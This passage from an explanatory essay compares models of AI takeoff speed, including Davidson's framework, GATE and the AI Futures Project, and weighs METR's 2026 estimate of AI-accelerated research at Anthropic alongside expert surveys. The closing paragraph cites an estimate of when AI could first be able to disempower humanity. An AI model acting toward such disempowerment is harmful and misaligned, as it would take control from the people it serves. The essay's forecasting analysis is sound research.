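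In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 operations to train with the algorithms of 2020. He also guesses that this is 10,000 times the effective compute needed for AI that can do 20 percent of tasks. The length of the takeoff is the time it takes to cross that gap. He expects effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during the takeoff, and thinks it could grow a hundredfold. At a constant rate, crossing the gap would take this long:

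| Yearly growth in effective compute | Gap of 10 times | Gap of 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 5.7 years |
| 20 times | 0.8 years | 3.1 years |
| 100 times | 0.5 years | 2.0 years |

The case for a gap as small as tenfold comes from comparing people with chimpanzees. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and tripling the size of an AI model takes roughly ten times as much training compute. If chimpanzees can't do even 20 percent of our cognitive tasks, a tenfold increase in training compute might be enough to take AI from 20 to 100 percent of them.

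Part of the case for a large gap is historical. Davidson suggests that people may already have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI could likewise take over the tasks that suit it, such as those where memory and constant attention help, long before it could do all of them.

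Davidson published forecasts under different assumptions, all conditional on full cognitive automation arriving by 2100. He described them as "not robust."

| Chance that takeoff takes less than | Main forecast | Counting only AI research tasks | If full automation needs 10^31 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25 percent | 10 percent | 40 percent |
| 3 years | 50 percent | 30 percent | 70 percent |
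| 10 years | 80 percent | 70 percent | 90 percent |

Takeoff looks slower when measured within AI research because Davidson expects AI to automate research before the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, it should already be speeding up its own development. In his simulations, this feedback shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

A lower training requirement also shortens the takeoff. Developers have increased training compute partly by using a larger share of the world's chips, and that share can't grow indefinitely. If full automation needs less compute, they can reach it while they can still increase their share.

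### Epoch AI's GATE

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, also starts with effective compute and the share of tasks that AI can do. It adds an economy in which investors decide how much to spend on chips, research and other capital, and raising investment quickly costs extra. GATE therefore forecasts economic output as well as AI capabilities. Users can change its assumptions in an online version.

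In a model like this, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, strongly affects when growth arrives. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, if σ is 0.5, output doubles when machines can do an unlimited amount of half of all work. It rises tenfold at 90 percent of work and a hundredfold at 99 percent. If σ is 0.3, the same three steps multiply output by only 1.3, 2.7 and 7. Most of the growth comes from the last few tasks, so the forecast depends heavily on how much compute those tasks require.

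In GATE, investors also foresee the returns to automation and spend accordingly. AT&T's managers knew what dial switching could do and still took decades to install it, because they had to change so many connected tasks. GATE makes rapid investment more expensive, which captures some of that delay, but probably not a company's decision to wait and then change everything at once.

### The AI Futures Project's model

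The AI Futures Project models research at the leading AI company rather than the whole economy. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that the company would value more than all its human software engineers. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when the company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

The model originally used METR's "time horizon" measurements to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its time horizon is the length of the longest coding tasks that AI can complete reliably, measured by how long they would take a person. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does.

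They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, by estimating how long the gain (uplift minus one) takes to double. For example, if engineers work three times as fast with AI, the gain is two. If the gain doubles every six months, it would be eight a year later, and engineers would work nine times as fast.

The choice of inputs can move the forecast by more than a year within a few months. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months of the model's release, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

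### Which shocks inform which inputs

The table gives a rough judgment of what the historical evidence can contribute to these models.

| Input | Closest shocks | How directly they inform it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | None | Not at all |
| σ between kinds of work | Japanese parts, Russian gas, remote work | Weakly |
| Returns to research | Soviet mathematicians, dismissed German scientists | Weakly |
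| σ between researchers and compute | Chip export controls | Hardly at all |
| Adoption delay | Dial telephones, electrification | Fairly directly, for existing firms |
| Where workers go | Dial telephones, Chinese imports | Directly, but only for partial automation |

The best evidence from natural experiments is about inputs that hardly affect AI capabilities. How long an insurance company takes to reorganize and what happens to its clerks make little difference to when AI could do the company's work. Both affect output, although where the workers go matters little if σ is high, as in Barnett's optimistic scenario. Davidson expects the capability takeoff to last about three years, but thinks AI would take about ten years to go from actually being used for 20 percent of tasks to more than 95 percent. He cites the decades that earlier technologies took to spread, resistance from workers and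 organizations, and caution about handing decisions to machines.

Research inputs have the opposite problem. The forecasts are sensitive to them, but the evidence is poor. For example, Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ between researchers and compute lead to opposite forecasts. Davidson's most influential input, the compute needed for full automation, has no historical counterpart. Factory electrification in the 1920s, for instance, had no similar threshold at which a large enough motor could run the factory by itself.

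### Discounting a borrowed estimate

A forecaster can learn from a past shock without assuming that its σ will hold for AI. The numbers below are illustrative, and the size of the discount is a judgment.

Suppose a forecaster initially thinks that σ between remote and in-person work is probably around 1, then reads a study of the pandemic that estimates it at 10. The forecaster works with the natural logarithm of σ because elasticities can't be negative and moving from 1 to 2 matters about as much as moving from 1 to 0.5. On this scale, the initial belief has a mean of 0 (ln 1) and a standard deviation of 0.7, and the study's estimate is 2.30 (ln 10) with a standard error of 0.3.

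The usual way to combine them gives the study a weight of

w = 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3² + t²)

Here t is the standard deviation of the transfer error, which is how far σ under advanced AI might differ from σ in the pandemic. Taking the pandemic estimate at face value means setting t to zero, which gives a w of 0.84. The new mean is then 0.84 × 2.30, or about 1.95, which corresponds to a σ of 7.

A t of 1.5 means the forecaster thinks the true value in the new setting could easily differ by a factor of four or five in either direction. The weight falls to 0.17, the mean to 0.40 and σ to 1.5.

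| Transfer error (t) | Weight on the study | Central forecast of σ | Chance that σ is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 percent | 7.0 | under 0.1 percent |
| 0.5 | 59 percent | 3.9 | 0.1 percent |
| 1.0 | 31 percent | 2.0 | 11 percent |
| 1.5 | 17 percent | 1.5 | 27 percent |

If nobody changes jobs, Barnett's formula implies that a hundredfold increase in remote work multiplies output by 30 when σ is 7 and by 11 when σ is 1.5. The last column matters at least as much, because with the large discount there is a 27 percent chance that σ is below 1, in which case the same increase multiplies output by less than five.

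A more precise study of the pandemic would barely improve the forecast. Even if its standard error fell to zero, the discounted forecast would still be 1.5, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about how well the result transfers to advanced AI. A rough estimate from a setting closer to advanced AI could improve the forecast more.

The calculation also assumes that σ is equally likely to be higher or lower in the new setting. A forecaster who expects σ to fall as remote work becomes very abundant should lower the estimate before applying the discount.

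### Evidence from inside AI companies

Modelers now rely less on history and more on measurements of AI research itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the most important one. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

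The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

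Readers can't check the rest of the case because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each supplies half. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and compute matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, tripling the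 rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and she thinks the current figure may be about ten because easier discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

METR's finding is indirect evidence about σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If σ were 0.5 and the two inputs had equal weights, algorithmic progress could not triple unless research compute also grew faster.

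Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic's compute for experiments probably grew too, since a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli models algorithmic progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs doubled, progress would double, and compute would account for 45 percent of the increase on a log scale. Tadepalli calculates that less than half of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI. This doesn't contradict METR's confidence about training compute, because experiments use a separate share of a company's chips. The split between labor and compute matters for forecasts because Anthropic can get more work from its models without new chips, but can't expand its experiments indefinitely without them.

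By contrast, Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's coverage in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organizational investment.

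A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps build its successors. The two accounts are compatible if AI's contribution grew quickly after the October report or made up for slower gains elsewhere. Anthropic's position is also less definite than METR's. In a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

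Neither Anthropic's nor Google DeepMind's experience is a natural experiment. Each company compared its recent progress with its own past, but its staff, methods and computing budget changed over the same period. No event outside the companies' control gave AI to some researchers and not to others. Google DeepMind can't serve as Anthropic's comparison group either, because its researchers also use AI heavily and it measures progress with a different index.

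An accident inside one company could provide better evidence. Suppose a security problem forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest internal model from half its research teams for two months. Comparing the two groups of teams would show what that model added, provided that the affected teams couldn't use the others' discoveries.

### What the AI Futures Project did with METR's estimate

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's report to estimate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is roughly 80 percent of the way from 1 to 1.9. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4 percent.

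They responded by keeping the model and discarding every simulated path that did not match the new estimate. They also tried several simpler extrapolations. Each method gives a date for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Model paths that match a 1.7-times speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Recent trend in uplift per benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
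| Anthropic's data on which research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
| Anthropic staff's reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had previously given a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

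The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on Anthropic's data. The earliest date also comes from paths to which the model had assigned a very low probability. Such a poor forecast may mean that the inputs were wrong or that the model's structure was wrong, and discarding paths can correct only the inputs. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but could not reach strong conclusions. When they also required the model to match a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

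The estimate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast is also uncertain. When METR included other companies' models, it got an acceleration of 1.4 times. If that were Anthropic's acceleration and AI caused 80 percent of it, AI would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, which would have been much less surprising.

The group's earlier forecasts were wrong in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent. Yet by their reading of METR's report, AI's effect on research is now five months ahead of the same scenario. Large errors in both directions within a year suggest that their uncertainty should be wider than any single version of the model implies.

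### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is the most detailed survey of opinion on these questions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with strong track records, and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year, above the 2 percent that government agencies typically forecast for the medium run.

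The surveyed economists gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. If it happened, they expected the US economy to grow 3.5 percent a year and labor force participation to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, with AI causing roughly half of the fall. Growth of 3.5 percent would make the US economy a quarter larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5 percent would, but it is far below the 25 percent a year implied by Barnett's tenfold forecast.

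Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how fast AI will improve. Even assuming the rapid scenario, economists' 80 percent interval for growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 percent. Better forecasts of capabilities would therefore leave most of this disagreement unresolved. The dispute is over bottlenecks, adoption and displaced workers, and past shocks provide evidence about these.

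Many of the economists already use that history. To explain their forecasts, some cited the decades that passed between the spread of electricity, cars and personal computers and the resulting productivity gains. Others pointed to human labor as a bottleneck, to slow construction of power plants and data centers, or to the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs.

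The appeal to precedent is the weakest of these reasons, since no rich country has had machines that could replace most of its workers. The argument from electricity is better but incomplete, because some of the delay was due to factories' lack of cheap power. The survey closed about eight months before METR's report, so the respondents might now think rapid progress is more likely.

### Does history favor a slow takeoff?

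The case for a gradual takeoff rests on how long people have taken to reorganize their work. Telephone exchanges in most cities, and most factories, took decades to change, even where the new machines worked well. Companies using AI have mostly seen small gains so far. If AI's effects depend on firms, laws and habits that change just as slowly, economic output should accelerate gradually even if capabilities improve quickly.

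Others argue that the same history is compatible with a fast takeoff, because the long delays came from partial automation. Fitting a machine into a job designed for a person takes years of redesign. Davidson points out that if AI went from 20 to 100 percent of tasks in a few years, companies would have little time for that redesign, and AI capable of replacing the whole job would arrive soon after AI capable of doing part of it. AI companies also face fewer obstacles when they use AI in their own research, since they already employ people who understand the technology and their experiments are less regulated than medical diagnosis. Davidson adds that a company might concentrate on improving its models until the research feedback runs out, then release far more capable systems all at once.

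A third group of forecasters could reasonably conclude that history provides little evidence about takeoff speed. We can't infer from any past shock how much compute full automation requires, and none put machines in charge of research. On that view, even a carefully discounted estimate of σ makes a forecast seem more precise than it is.

Evidence on adoption and shortages gives good reason to expect delays before AI raises output in ordinary firms. But we can't infer much about capabilities from slow adoption, because it doesn't show whether AI research will speed up. Slow adoption would limit that research only if AI companies ran short of money, chips or energy that the wider economy supplies.

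Economic growth could look ordinary well into a fast capability takeoff. In 2023 Davidson estimated a roughly 15 percent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. He calculated that $3 trillion corresponds to automating only about 6 percent of cognitive tasks.
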